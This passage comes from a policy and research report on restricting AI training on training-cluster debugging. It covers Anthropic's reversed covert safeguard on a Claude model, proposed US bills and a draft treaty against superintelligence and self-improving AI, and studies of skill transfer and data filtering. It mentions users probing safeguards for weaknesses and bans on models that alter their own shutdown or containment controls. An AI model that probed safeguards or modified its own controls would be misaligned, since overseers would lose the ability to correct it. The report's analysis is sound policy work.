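Critics objected within hours of the release. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the charge that AI labs exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, said it would hinder people building AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

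Anthropic apologised on 10 June and updated the system card the next day. Under the new version, flagged requests to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user is told. Companies that call Fable 5 from their own software get a refusal with a reason, and can arrange for another model to handle the request.

In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. A hidden one can be targeted more narrowly, which allowed Anthropic to launch quickly with very few false positives. The company warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the replacement. The 0.03 percent estimate describes the hidden version, so it may understate how many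 requests the visible one affects.

#### Anthropic's reason and Howard's objection

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company has a restriction because it worries about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it argues that a technical barrier is still useful because it avoids helping the companies most willing to break those terms.

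Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, argued for the opposite approach. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he said that a company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. He reasoned that the frontier would then not advance and no company would gain a dangerous lead. He said Anthropic was instead keeping the ability for itself, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement, but he argued that a company that does should start with its own staff.

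Howard's alternative would not work quite as he describes, because a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. But his criticism of Anthropic's policy is strong for cluster debugging. Anthropic already uses Claude to repair its own clusters, so the restriction can slow its competitors but not Anthropic itself.

#### How the safeguard treats a debugging request

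The safeguard restricts only requests, so it doesn't limit how many simulated cluster failures Anthropic can use to train Claude. The terms of service do affect training at other companies. A rival that collected Claude's successful repairs to train a competing model would presumably violate the terms, even if every repair involved a database.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, describes a "narrow set" of restricted tasks. The examples still include distributed training infrastructure and chip design, as well as writing kernels for certain non-standard chips, but no longer include pretraining software. The automatic checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, not just the user's latest message.

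This matters for debugging because a short request like "Find out why this job stopped" doesn't describe the job, but the logs and code that the agent then opens may show a language model training on thousands of GPUs. The agent could start work on Fable 5 and switch to Opus partway through the investigation. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, which may trigger the check again.

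The same question about a hung weather model or a stalled etcd cluster should get through. The outcome is harder to predict for a small university training job, which is not frontier development but whose logs contain the same NCCL errors and kinds of code. Anthropic acknowledges in its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, that benign machine learning work can trigger the restriction.

That guide defines the category as requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. It emphasises competition, whereas the system card emphasised the pace and safety of AI development. Under this definition, the limit depends partly on who is asking. A hospital and a rival lab could send identical logs, and an automatic check given only those logs could not reliably tell which of them was building a competing model.

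Some evidence suggests that the checks have become more precise. As of September 2026, Anthropic counted frontier model development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It is confident enough to charge customers for these refusals even when the model returns no output, partly to make large-scale probing more expensive. But it gives no rate for this category, so an infrastructure engineer cannot tell how often to expect a mistaken refusal.

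It is less clear which models the restriction covers. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, mentions the biology and cybersecurity safeguards but not the frontier development safeguard, although the help page applies that safeguard to Fable 5.1. The developer guide also covers several other Claude models but doesn't specify which of them restrict frontier development.

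### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Howard's objection would be weaker against a law that also covered what companies do internally. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled such a bill on 23 September 2026, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

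The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

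The part most relevant to cluster debugging is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first, as quoted by Reason, a libertarian magazine, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six, and deployment includes use inside a company.

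This ban covers what a finished model can do, so training tasks matter only if they affect its capabilities. A court's interpretation of two verbs would determine whether skill at cluster debugging made a model illegal.

Reason questions whether even doubling the pace of progress would meet the "greatly accelerate" threshold. When Anthropic assesses its own models for this risk, it looks for a sustained doubling caused by AI. Cluster debugging alone would fall short of that standard. Preventing every interruption on a cluster like Meta's 32,000-GPU one would speed up a run by only about 5 percent, though performance work can achieve more.

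"Automate" is more troublesome because the bill doesn't say how much of the work an agent must automate. If the word means automating all of AI research and development, an agent that only repairs clusters does not qualify. If automating one part is enough, the agent probably does qualify, since engineering is part of how developers make models. But an agent that writes test code or cleans data would also qualify, so the bill would cover most capable coding models. A hospital or cloud company that kept such a model for its own servers could then be guilty of possessing it.

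Reason argues that the bill already reaches too far. The sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI, and by that description the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Reason also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

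The sponsors might accept the first criticism, since they want to stop development they consider out of control. The lack of a clear boundary is a harder problem for them. A developer that trained a model on thousands of cluster failures, without checking how much the model could then speed up AI research, might well count as reckless. The safest response for developers would be to avoid such tasks, along with many ordinary coding tasks. The capability ban could therefore discourage training on cluster debugging without mentioning it.

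The distinction would matter little to a frontier developer during the pause, because the pause would stop advanced AI development whatever tasks it involved. The rules after the pause could limit training tasks if the new department required developers to list them in their plans.

The bill has been introduced but has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

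### Narrower bans on self-improvement

Casar later made a smaller proposal, posting "Ban RSI" in early November 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones. A day before his post, the evaluation group METR had published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research and development.

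In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called a "skinny bill" against RSI a really important priority for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader act. As Reason notes, that act does not define RSI, so the skinny bill would need its own definition before anyone could apply it to debugging.

Representative Ro Khanna's more detailed plan, the Human Control Over AI Act, would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026). It would also ban models that change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls. As of 29 September, Khanna had shared a summary with CNBC and planned to introduce the bill.

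GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug its own training, which makes it a useful test case for both plans. People were designing the model and supervising the work, although the help sounds like self-improvement. Fixing a bug also lets planned training continue without necessarily making the next model better than intended. A definition that required the AI system to design its successor would exclude this help, while one that covered any substantial contribution to a successor would include it and might also include an agent that only replaced faulty nodes.

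Khanna's plan would give regulators a way to examine training tasks directly. The agency would license training as well as deployment, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report to it. They might see even the training environments that a developer makes for itself. The agency could make a licence conditional on leaving out certain tasks, though the published outline doesn't require this. It would first have to decide whether fixing a simulated network fault was one of those tasks.

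Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would track AI self-improvement and let NIST, the US standards agency, follow these capabilities as they develop, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It would not set any limits. The tracking could help decide whether a ban should cover distributed-systems and cluster debugging if it measured how much time faster repairs save in developing a new model. The published figures from Meta and ByteDance do not establish this.

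### A draft treaty on research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, have drafted an international treaty that goes beyond finished systems. *Article VIII* restricts research that would advance the frontier of AI or make the treaty harder to enforce. Two of its five categories bear on clusters:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would raise capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient;
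- distributed or decentralised training methods, and methods suited to widely available or consumer hardware.

An international body would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and prohibit "banned" research. They also could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research.

The article does not state whether fixing a fault counts as research. The most natural reading is that a routine repair does not. An engineer who removes a defective GPU, or turns off a timer that someone left running, restores a known method to its normal performance. The repair does not improve the method, and other developers learn nothing new from it.

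The reading becomes less certain when a repair also improves the design. Meta's system for letting groups of GPUs drop out and rejoin a run began as a response to faults, but it is also a more efficient way to train across many machines, so it would fall under both categories. ByteDance's fast checkpoints would probably fall under the first. Ant Group's matrix padding is harder to classify because it greatly improved efficiency but applied a principle that GPU programmers already knew.

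The literal meaning of "distributed training methods" covers how every large model is now trained, since no frontier model fits on one machine. The article's stated purpose includes protecting the treaty's enforcement, so the drafters may have meant only training spread over many small or distant sites, which would be harder for inspectors to find. In that case, a better way to diagnose a hang within one large, declared data centre would be less of a concern under the second category, though it could still fall under the first.

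If training on debugging tasks produces a more capable frontier model, the training environment might itself be an improvement to the methods used to create such models. The same argument applies to an environment built from database outages or accounting exercises. On this reading, the article would restrict any new training task that made frontier models better, whether it involved a training cluster or a web service.

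### Ordinary operations work

The sponsors' summary of S. 5493, the published outline of Khanna's bill and the treaty article contain no exception for people who keep databases, web services or scientific computers running. Anthropic comes closest to addressing them when it says the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. It does not explain how the safeguard treats a fault that could occur on either an AI cluster or a cluster used for other work.

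Anthropic has a procedure for legitimate dual-use work in other fields. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme, and a similar programme gives vetted life scientists access to abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public version. The help page lists no equivalent for infrastructure engineers, who can report a mistaken block or continue with the weaker model. This may be because the affected group is small, but verification would also be harder here, because a cloud provider can be both a legitimate operator and a competing AI developer.

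The treaty would leave such cases to its research body, which could clarify the categories, answer researchers' questions and update the definitions as conditions changed. A note to the article describes a comparable problem with nuclear research in the US. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted the relevant information, and a new act in 1954 let private companies receive some of it so that a civilian nuclear industry could develop. Cluster operations already support a large civilian industry, so regulators would have less time to work out an exception than the eight years between those acts.

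## Would permitted tasks teach the excluded skill anyway?

The value of excluding cluster tasks depends mostly on transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. If an agent can learn to debug training clusters well by practicing on database and web-service outages, a rule that excludes only the cluster tasks achieves little. Studies suggest that much of the skill would transfer, especially in large models trained on varied tasks. But none of the studies tested an agent on a training cluster, so this is an inference from related work.

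### From one system's outages to another's

The closest evidence comes from online services. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-weight model to diagnose faults in systems made of many programs that call one another. Given a summary of measurements and logs, the model identifies the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it began. They found places where the model's own answers started from the same analysis but reached different conclusions, and trained it to prefer the more accurate answer, without reinforcement learning.

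After training on faults in a bank's system, the model diagnosed faults in four systems it had never seen. On three of them, it got every detail right in 10.7, 6.4 and 70 percent of incidents (the last from only ten incidents), compared with 1.6, 0 and 40 percent for a model more than three times its size. On the fourth, where an answer only had to identify the faulty component, the larger model did better, at 88.6 percent to 68.6. Lee and colleagues think the training carried over because different systems share underlying problems, such as overloaded processors and network faults.

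However, Lee and colleagues did not test the model on those four systems without its bank training, so some of its advantage may have come from the summaries it read. Results from three other systems suggest that the summaries matter a lot. With a standard summary, the untrained model fully diagnosed about 4 percent of incidents. When they added how often each signal looks abnormal when nothing is wrong, the score rose to 20 percent. Training on incidents from the same systems raised it to 33 percent. Better information therefore helped at least as much as training did, and an exclusion rule would not restrict that information.

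Training can also produce a very narrow skill. Lee and colleagues tested ThinkFL, a model trained with reinforcement learning to find faults in an online shop. It never produced a complete diagnosis, even on data from the same shop software. It had learned to name only the faulty component, and it left out the fault's type and time even when the prompt asked for them.

### Transfer between different kinds of task

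Small models often transfer little of what they learn to other tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 and 7 billion weights in one of five simulated environments, then tested them in all five. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. The average gain in the other four environments was just over 3 points.

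Results for individual pairs of tasks varied widely around those averages. Training the larger model to answer questions with a search engine raised its score in a simulated web shop from 28.6 to 47.1, because it had learned to write better queries and pick out the relevant details. Training it in a grid world that listed the available actions at every step cut its web-shop score to about 10, apparently because it had learned to rely on the list. Cluster and database incidents are more like the search and shopping pair, since both kinds of incident involve reading logs and running commands in a terminal.

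*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on one kind of task usually made it worse at others. For example, training a model with 8 billion weights on household chores cut its success rate at online shopping from 34.4 to 15.2 percent. How realistic the training environment was, and how closely its text resembled the test, mattered less than expected. Models kept their other skills best when the environment gave them a lot of information and required long plans. Database and web-service incidents have both properties, so an exclusion rule would still leave developers with the kind of training task that seems to transfer best.

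Larger models trained on more varied tasks have shown broader gains. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights on 1,700 coding and terminal tasks, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks. They compared its attempts before and after training and found that it had become better at meeting every requirement, protecting features that already worked and building its own tests. In one case it had to write a program to decompress files, with no existing program to check its work against. It first wrote a compressor to create test files, although no training task had involved compression. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new subject knowledge.

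Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, report transfer between less similar tasks. They trained a model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and web research, and it became better at repairing software. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. They hypothesize that the length and structure of the office tasks caused the improvement, but have not yet shown this. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) reports a similar gain in software repair after supervised fine-tuning on terminal tasks.

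| Study | Training tasks | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | 1,700 coding and terminal tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Mehta and colleagues | 1,700 coding and terminal tasks | Terminal-Bench 3, which includes operations and machine learning | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Mehta and colleagues | 1,700 coding and terminal tasks | SWE-Marathon, software projects lasting hours | 5% | 25% |
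| Ritchie and colleagues | 363 office tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| *LiteCoder-Terminal*, larger model | Terminal tasks | SWE-bench, software repairs | 5.8% | 13.0% |

Some of these results rest on few tasks. SWE-Marathon has only 20, and the model went from solving one to solving five. Mehta and Ritchie also work for Surge AI, which supplies training tasks and benefits if those tasks seem widely useful. Even so, agents repairing live systems often lack the habit of checking their work, so ordinary coding tasks that teach it might improve cluster debugging without involving a distributed system.

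AI developers report mixed results on whether training on some tasks improves performance on others. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reinforcement learning on a wide range of artificial tasks improved results on three tool-use benchmarks, while training on coding and search alone did not. But *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that large-scale training on coding tasks also improved mathematics, general reasoning and other agentic tasks. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports some improvement in a simulated terminal that was not used in training. Developers under an exclusion rule could still train on many varied tasks.

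### Which parts of the skill might need direct practice?

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built a collection of problems called Guru to study transfer between six domains. They took 3,000 problems from each domain and trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on each domain separately and on all six together.

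Models got better at mathematics, coding and science even when they trained on problems from other domains. They made large gains on logic puzzles, questions about tables and simulation (predicting a program's inputs or outputs) only when they trained on those domains directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice in another domain could bring out what they knew.

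Training in other domains raised scores on easy mathematics and coding tests much more than on hard ones. When the smaller model trained on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture of difficulties, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.8 to 21.7 percent, but its score on a simple coding test fell from 82.3 to 73.1 percent.

If the same pattern holds for clusters, transfer should be strongest for faults that people have written about at length. Manuals for Kubernetes, Slurm and PyTorch are public, and so is a large literature on deadlocks and timeouts. Companies publish much less about how a very large model's training loss behaves when a chip silently corrupts data, so diagnosing that fault may take direct practice. The comparison is loose, though, because Guru's problems require a single answer, not a long investigation.

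### What happens when developers withhold data

Research on removing abilities has mostly dealt with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In one experiment, researchers filtered out text about biological threats and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models lacked the targeted knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after pretraining. But they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

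Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They compared dropping whole documents from the training data with dropping only the medical words and phrases. When they dropped only the words and phrases, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Dropping whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

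The model trained without the medical words scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on tests of biology and other subjects. However, a stricter filter made models worse at predicting biology text, which shows how hard it is to protect knowledge closely related to what is being removed. Filtering was also ten times more robust to retraining than a leading method that tries to erase knowledge after training.

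**Selective gradient masking** trains a model on the unwanted material but confines what it learns from that material to a dedicated set of weights, which developers can then delete. Researchers used it to remove one language from a model trained on two, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the text was mislabeled, it was better than filtering at removing the target while keeping everything else. Restoring the biology took seven times as many further training steps as after RMU, a method that removes knowledge from a finished model.

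### Why the same approach may fail for debugging

These experiments mostly removed facts, which a model can hardly guess if it has never read them. Debugging is a procedure that a model learns by practice and builds from general skills. To trace a hung training job, an agent has to read logs, compare machines, form a hypothesis and test it. It can practise all of these steps by debugging a database.

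An exclusion rule also removes far less than a pretraining filter, because the model would already have read NCCL manuals, error messages and discussions before reinforcement learning began. Removing that text as well would make the model worse at operating ordinary systems, since the same text explains timeouts, network faults and deadlocks. Rathi and Radford could draw a workable line between medicine and biology, but most of the skills an engineer uses on a training cluster are shared with other fields.

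Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that withholding data works only if developers find almost every example that contributes to an ability. Nobody can yet reliably trace abilities to particular examples, and models can sometimes infer the missing information from harmless data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. The same could easily happen with coding tasks, because many involve a stuck process or a slow network but aren't labelled as distributed-systems work.

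The filtering experiments give one reason not to assume that exclusion would fail. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, at least when they compared each model with one trained on unfiltered data. Marosi and Antal found that models need less data to regain a withheld skill as they improve, which suggests the opposite. The two studies measure different things, and neither involves practice in a live system.

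### Is machine learning research one skill or many?

The same question has come up in an online debate about AI research as a whole. The writer who started the debate argued that nobody becomes a chess grandmaster by mastering the general skill of learning chess and then spending an hour on the game. On this view, AI systems will get better at each job mainly by training on that job, and there may be no single skill of machine learning research that improves everything else.

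A critic of the chess comparison objected that a chess player has one goal, while developers want AI systems that can do many things, so general skills are worth teaching. The critic also thought that labs focus on machine learning research mainly because they hope to start a cycle of self-improvement, a motive the comparison leaves out.

Another participant argued that a few narrow skills might be enough to start that cycle. If AI systems could build training environments and debug training problems, they could turn puzzles from their own work into new training tasks. They would need to understand a subject well enough to pose puzzles they could not yet solve, and solving each one would prepare them for harder ones. Someone replied that this was plausible but that computing power would probably limit it. It might also take fewer resources for an AI system to delegate a job to a specialist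 than to learn it, so the gains would be spread over many systems.

One participant in the debate thought that some debugging skills generalise, such as noticing unstable training, choosing suitable settings and avoiding known traps in common software. The participant thought that others do not, such as noticing that a model has learned to score well only by exploiting a quirk in its training environment. Debugging most cluster faults is more like the first kind of skill. Debugging faults that appear only as worse learning is closer to the second, because recognising them depends on what the particular model is supposed to learn.

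*AutoEnv* (2025) gives some support to the view that skills are narrow. It tested eight ways for agents to learn across 36 environments, and the benefit of any single method shrank quickly as the number of environments grew. This is evidence against a universal learning skill, but an exclusion rule could fail even without one. Permitted tasks would only need enough in common with cluster debugging to teach it.

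### Giving the agent a written procedure

A capable agent may also be able to debug clusters without training on them if it is given instructions, such as the written procedures AMD ships for diagnosing training jobs. Similarly, models trained without text on biological threats could still use that information when it was provided in a prompt.

A developer can also use reinforcement learning to improve the instructions. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a separate policy that learns from records of past investigations which step to take next. During a new investigation, the policy can add its suggestion to the prompt of an agent that diagnoses service outages. Like AMD's instructions, this method leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

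Instructions have limits, at least for small models. In 640 attempts at the bank's incidents, Lee and colleagues' untrained model always considered several possible causes and how a fault might have spread. But in 68 percent of the attempts, its final answer did not match its own analysis of the spread. A worked example helped mainly when it happened to name the same faulty component. The model could follow a procedure and still lack the judgement to use the result. Practice on ordinary outages might supply that judgement, and a written procedure could then fill in the details specific to training clusters.

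### An experiment that would settle the matter

The following experiment is this reference's own design. A researcher would train three copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, each on a different set of tasks:

- **Model A** trains on coding tasks, ordinary distributed-systems incidents and training-cluster incidents.
- **Model B** trains on coding tasks and ordinary distributed-systems incidents, but no training-cluster incidents.
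- **Model C** trains on coding and office tasks, with no distributed-systems incidents at all.

The three sets would contain the same number of tasks at similar difficulty, so that no copy gets more practice than another. A fourth copy would get no further training and serve as a baseline. The ordinary incidents could come from a benchmark like *SREGym*, whose developers plan to adapt it for reinforcement learning training.

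All four copies would then face unseen faults on a small training cluster. The test could follow the design of Fu and colleagues, who run each incident on a temporary cluster with adjustable faults and a steady workload. The workload would be a training job, and the grader would check that the job resumes and that the model being trained learns as it should. The faults should differ in type from those used in training, so that a copy can't pass by recognising a familiar one. *AOI* (2026), which describes agents for cloud diagnosis, used 11 types of fault for training and 15 others for testing.

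If A, B and C are the three models' pass rates, the share of the benefit that survives the exclusion of cluster tasks is

share = (B − C) / (A − C)

Suppose the pass rates for A, B and C are 60, 54 and 30 percent. The share is (54 − 30)/(60 − 30), or 0.8, so excluding cluster tasks would remove only a fifth of the gain from distributed-systems training. If A and C are almost equal, the share means little, and the answer has to come from the pass rates themselves.

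| Result | Interpretation | Rule it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A and B about equal, C much lower | Ordinary incidents teach the skill | Exclude all distributed-systems tasks or none |
| A much higher, B and C about equal | The skill needs direct practice | Exclude only cluster tasks |
| A, B and C about equal | Neither kind of incident adds much | No exclusion of these tasks; limit capabilities or use instead |
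| Clear gaps between all three | Part of the skill transfers | Exclude only the kinds of cluster task where A far outperforms B |

The test would need many incidents. With 20 independent incidents and pass rates near 50 percent, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. With 200 incidents, it falls to about 5 points, enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. The researcher should report hangs, hardware faults, scheduling problems and learning problems separately, because the average could be high even if the skill failed to transfer to one of them.

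The researcher could extend the experiment to test how long any benefit of exclusion might last. The first extension would repeat the test with a written procedure in the prompt. If model B then caught up with model A, a developer could get around the exclusion by writing good instructions. The second would train model B on a few cluster tasks at a time and count how many it needed to match model A. If 20 were enough, a small breach of the rule would remove the benefit. The third would run the experiment at two model sizes to see whether the gap shrinks as models improve.

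A large developer could afford this experiment. Mehta and colleagues trained their trillion-weight model on 64 GPUs, and training each of the three models three times would take nine roughly similar runs. But a strict exclusion rule would forbid training model A, so regulators would have to commission the experiment before the rule took effect or exempt it.

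## Which tests could sort these tasks, and how does each perform on examples?

A developer under an exclusion rule would have to decide task by task what the rule covers. Published proposals set limits for training runs and finished models rather than for single debugging tasks. Three of the five tests below adapt published ideas, and the other two are original to this report.

- *Vocabulary and tools:* does the task mention NCCL or Slurm? This test is the reference's own, and a simple text search could apply it.
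- *Workload:* does the failing job train a neural network? This is also the reference's own, and is the most literal reading of "machine learning engineering task".
- *Scale:* does the task depict a system with more than a set number of accelerators? MacAskill's proposal, published by Forethought, applies only above a threshold of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft of the treaty discussed earlier, would monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs.
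- *Stated purpose:* do the developer's records say that the task should make a model better at AI research and development? MacAskill would restrict training runs according to their aim. Applying the idea to single tasks is new here.
- *Measured effect:* does training on the task raise scores on unseen training-infrastructure incidents? MacAskill would audit what a model can do at intervals during training. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* sets a danger threshold at AI that could triple the pace of a lab's software progress. Using unseen incidents to judge training tasks is this reference's own adaptation.

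### Ten tasks

In the table, "exclude" means the rule would keep the task out of training, and "depends" means the short description is not detailed enough to decide. The scale test uses the treaty's threshold of 16 GPUs. The climate model runs on ordinary processors, and the hospital is fine-tuning an existing model on its own records. The purpose column assumes that an honest developer built each task for the people it describes, and built the last two for its own training runs. The entries in the last column are predictions based on how closely each fault resembles one on a training cluster, because nobody has measured these effects.

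| Task | Vocabulary | Workload | Scale | Purpose | Effect (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database replication lag | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Unclear |
| Consensus election loop | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Unclear |
| Kubernetes eviction fault | Keep | Depends | Depends | Keep | Probably exclude |
| Slurm priority bug at a university | Exclude | Depends | Depends | Keep | Probably exclude |
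| MPI deadlock in a climate model | Depends | Keep | Keep | Keep | Probably exclude |
| Packet loss in a storage cluster | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Unclear |
| Collective timeout in a model-serving system | Exclude | Keep | Depends | Keep | Probably exclude |
| Hang in an eight-GPU hospital fine-tuning job | Exclude | Exclude | Keep | Keep | Probably exclude |
| Corrupt checkpoint in a 4,096-GPU pretraining run | Depends | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Probably exclude |
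| Straggler detection in the same run | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Probably exclude |

The straggler task is the only one that all five tests exclude. The first four tests keep the replication lag, election loop and packet loss tasks. Most of the disagreement is about the remaining tasks.

The vocabulary test excludes the university's Slurm bug even if every job in the queue simulates proteins. It would also exclude the climate model if Slurm had started the job. But it could miss the corrupt checkpoint, because a task that contains only the damaged file and the code that loads it may mention neither word.

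The workload test separates the serving timeout from the hospital's hang, although one stuck process could cause both. The test is also hard to apply to schedulers, because a priority bug delays whatever jobs are in the queue. Serving software that generates a model's attempts during reinforcement learning is hard to classify too, because it doesn't update any weights, but the training run stops when it fails.

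The scale test keeps the hospital's job and excludes the large pretraining run, which fits the concern about frontier AI. But the treaty's drafters chose 16 GPUs for reasons unrelated to what a debugging task teaches. They calculated that a cluster of that size would need 7.3 days to reach the amount of computation that triggers monitoring and two years to reach the amount that is banned. It would also have cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists own one, and inspectors may struggle to find clusters much smaller than 100 chips. A regulator would also have to count the machines a task depicts, not the ones that run it, because a few software containers can stand in for 4,096 GPUs.

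Another difficulty is deciding which GPUs to count in the serving system. If each copy of the model runs on eight GPUs, the fault affects eight, but the whole service may use hundreds.

The purpose test gives sensible answers in the table because the developer is honest and each task has one purpose. The draft treaty similarly permits research on particular applications, including medical diagnostics and climate modelling, as long as the research doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. In practice, a developer might build the Kubernetes task for cloud customers and then also use the trained model on its own cluster.

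The measured-effect test differs most from the others. It would probably exclude the climate model's deadlock, even though that task has nothing to do with AI, because engineers also look for the odd process among hundreds when a training job hangs. If an exclusion rule is meant to withhold a skill, this test measures the right thing. But it would also remove ordinary operations work that the rule's supporters may have wanted to keep.

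It also takes the most compute of any of the tests. One task among thousands has too small an effect to measure, so a developer would have to test whole families of similar tasks. Sorting ten families would take at least eleven training runs, one for each family and one for comparison. The comparison run would need to include the same amount of ordinary coding practice. Otherwise, the test might exclude even spreadsheet tasks, since those can improve software repair too.

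In Forethought's example of tripled progress, the amount of computing a lab needs for a given result used to halve every 12 months and now halves every four. Cluster repair alone could not come close to that speedup, so a test for debugging tasks would need a much lower threshold. No published work suggests one.

Combining tests removes some of the odd results. A rule that excluded a task only if the job trained a neural network on more than 16 accelerators would exclude the two pretraining tasks. It would keep the hospital's job and the serving system, and would exclude the two scheduler faults only if they disrupted large training jobs. MacAskill's combination of scale and aim gives much the same result, provided the developer is honest.

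### A good filter would still remove mostly harmless tasks

Large developers have too many tasks for people to classify each one from scratch, so they would probably start with an automatic filter. Suppose a developer has 50,000 tasks, including 1,000 true targets, and its filter catches 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

targets removed = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

harmless tasks removed = 0.05 × 49,000 = 2,450

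share of removed tasks that were targets = 950 / (950 + 2,450) = 28%

Almost three-quarters of the tasks the filter removes are harmless, because there are 49 harmless tasks for every target. The developer would have to cut the rate of false flags from 5 percent to 1.9 percent for targets to make up half of the removed tasks, and to about 0.2 percent for them to make up 90 percent.

Rarer targets make this much worse. If their share were 0.03 percent, the figure that Fortune (2026) reported for Anthropic's original limit on customers' requests, only 15 of the 50,000 tasks would be targets. The filter would catch about 14 of them and remove about 2,500 harmless tasks, so fewer than 1 percent of the removed tasks would be targets.

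The false flags would also be spread unevenly. A filter for cluster debugging is more likely to flag a database outage than a spreadsheet task. If 5,000 of the harmless tasks involved distributed systems and all 2,450 false flags fell on them, the developer would lose almost half of its harmless distributed-systems tasks.

People could review the flagged tasks and restore the harmless ones. At 15 minutes each, 3,400 tasks would take 850 hours, or about five months for one person, which a large developer could easily staff. Finding the 50 targets that the filter missed would be harder, since reviewers would have to read the other 46,600 tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a similar difficulty with pretraining text, where the data sets are so large that developers can't easily be sure they have removed every harmful example. Reinforcement learning uses far fewer items,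 so a full review is at least possible. But reviewers would still need a definition of a target, and the ten-task table shows how much they could disagree.

### How a task could pass without changing the lesson

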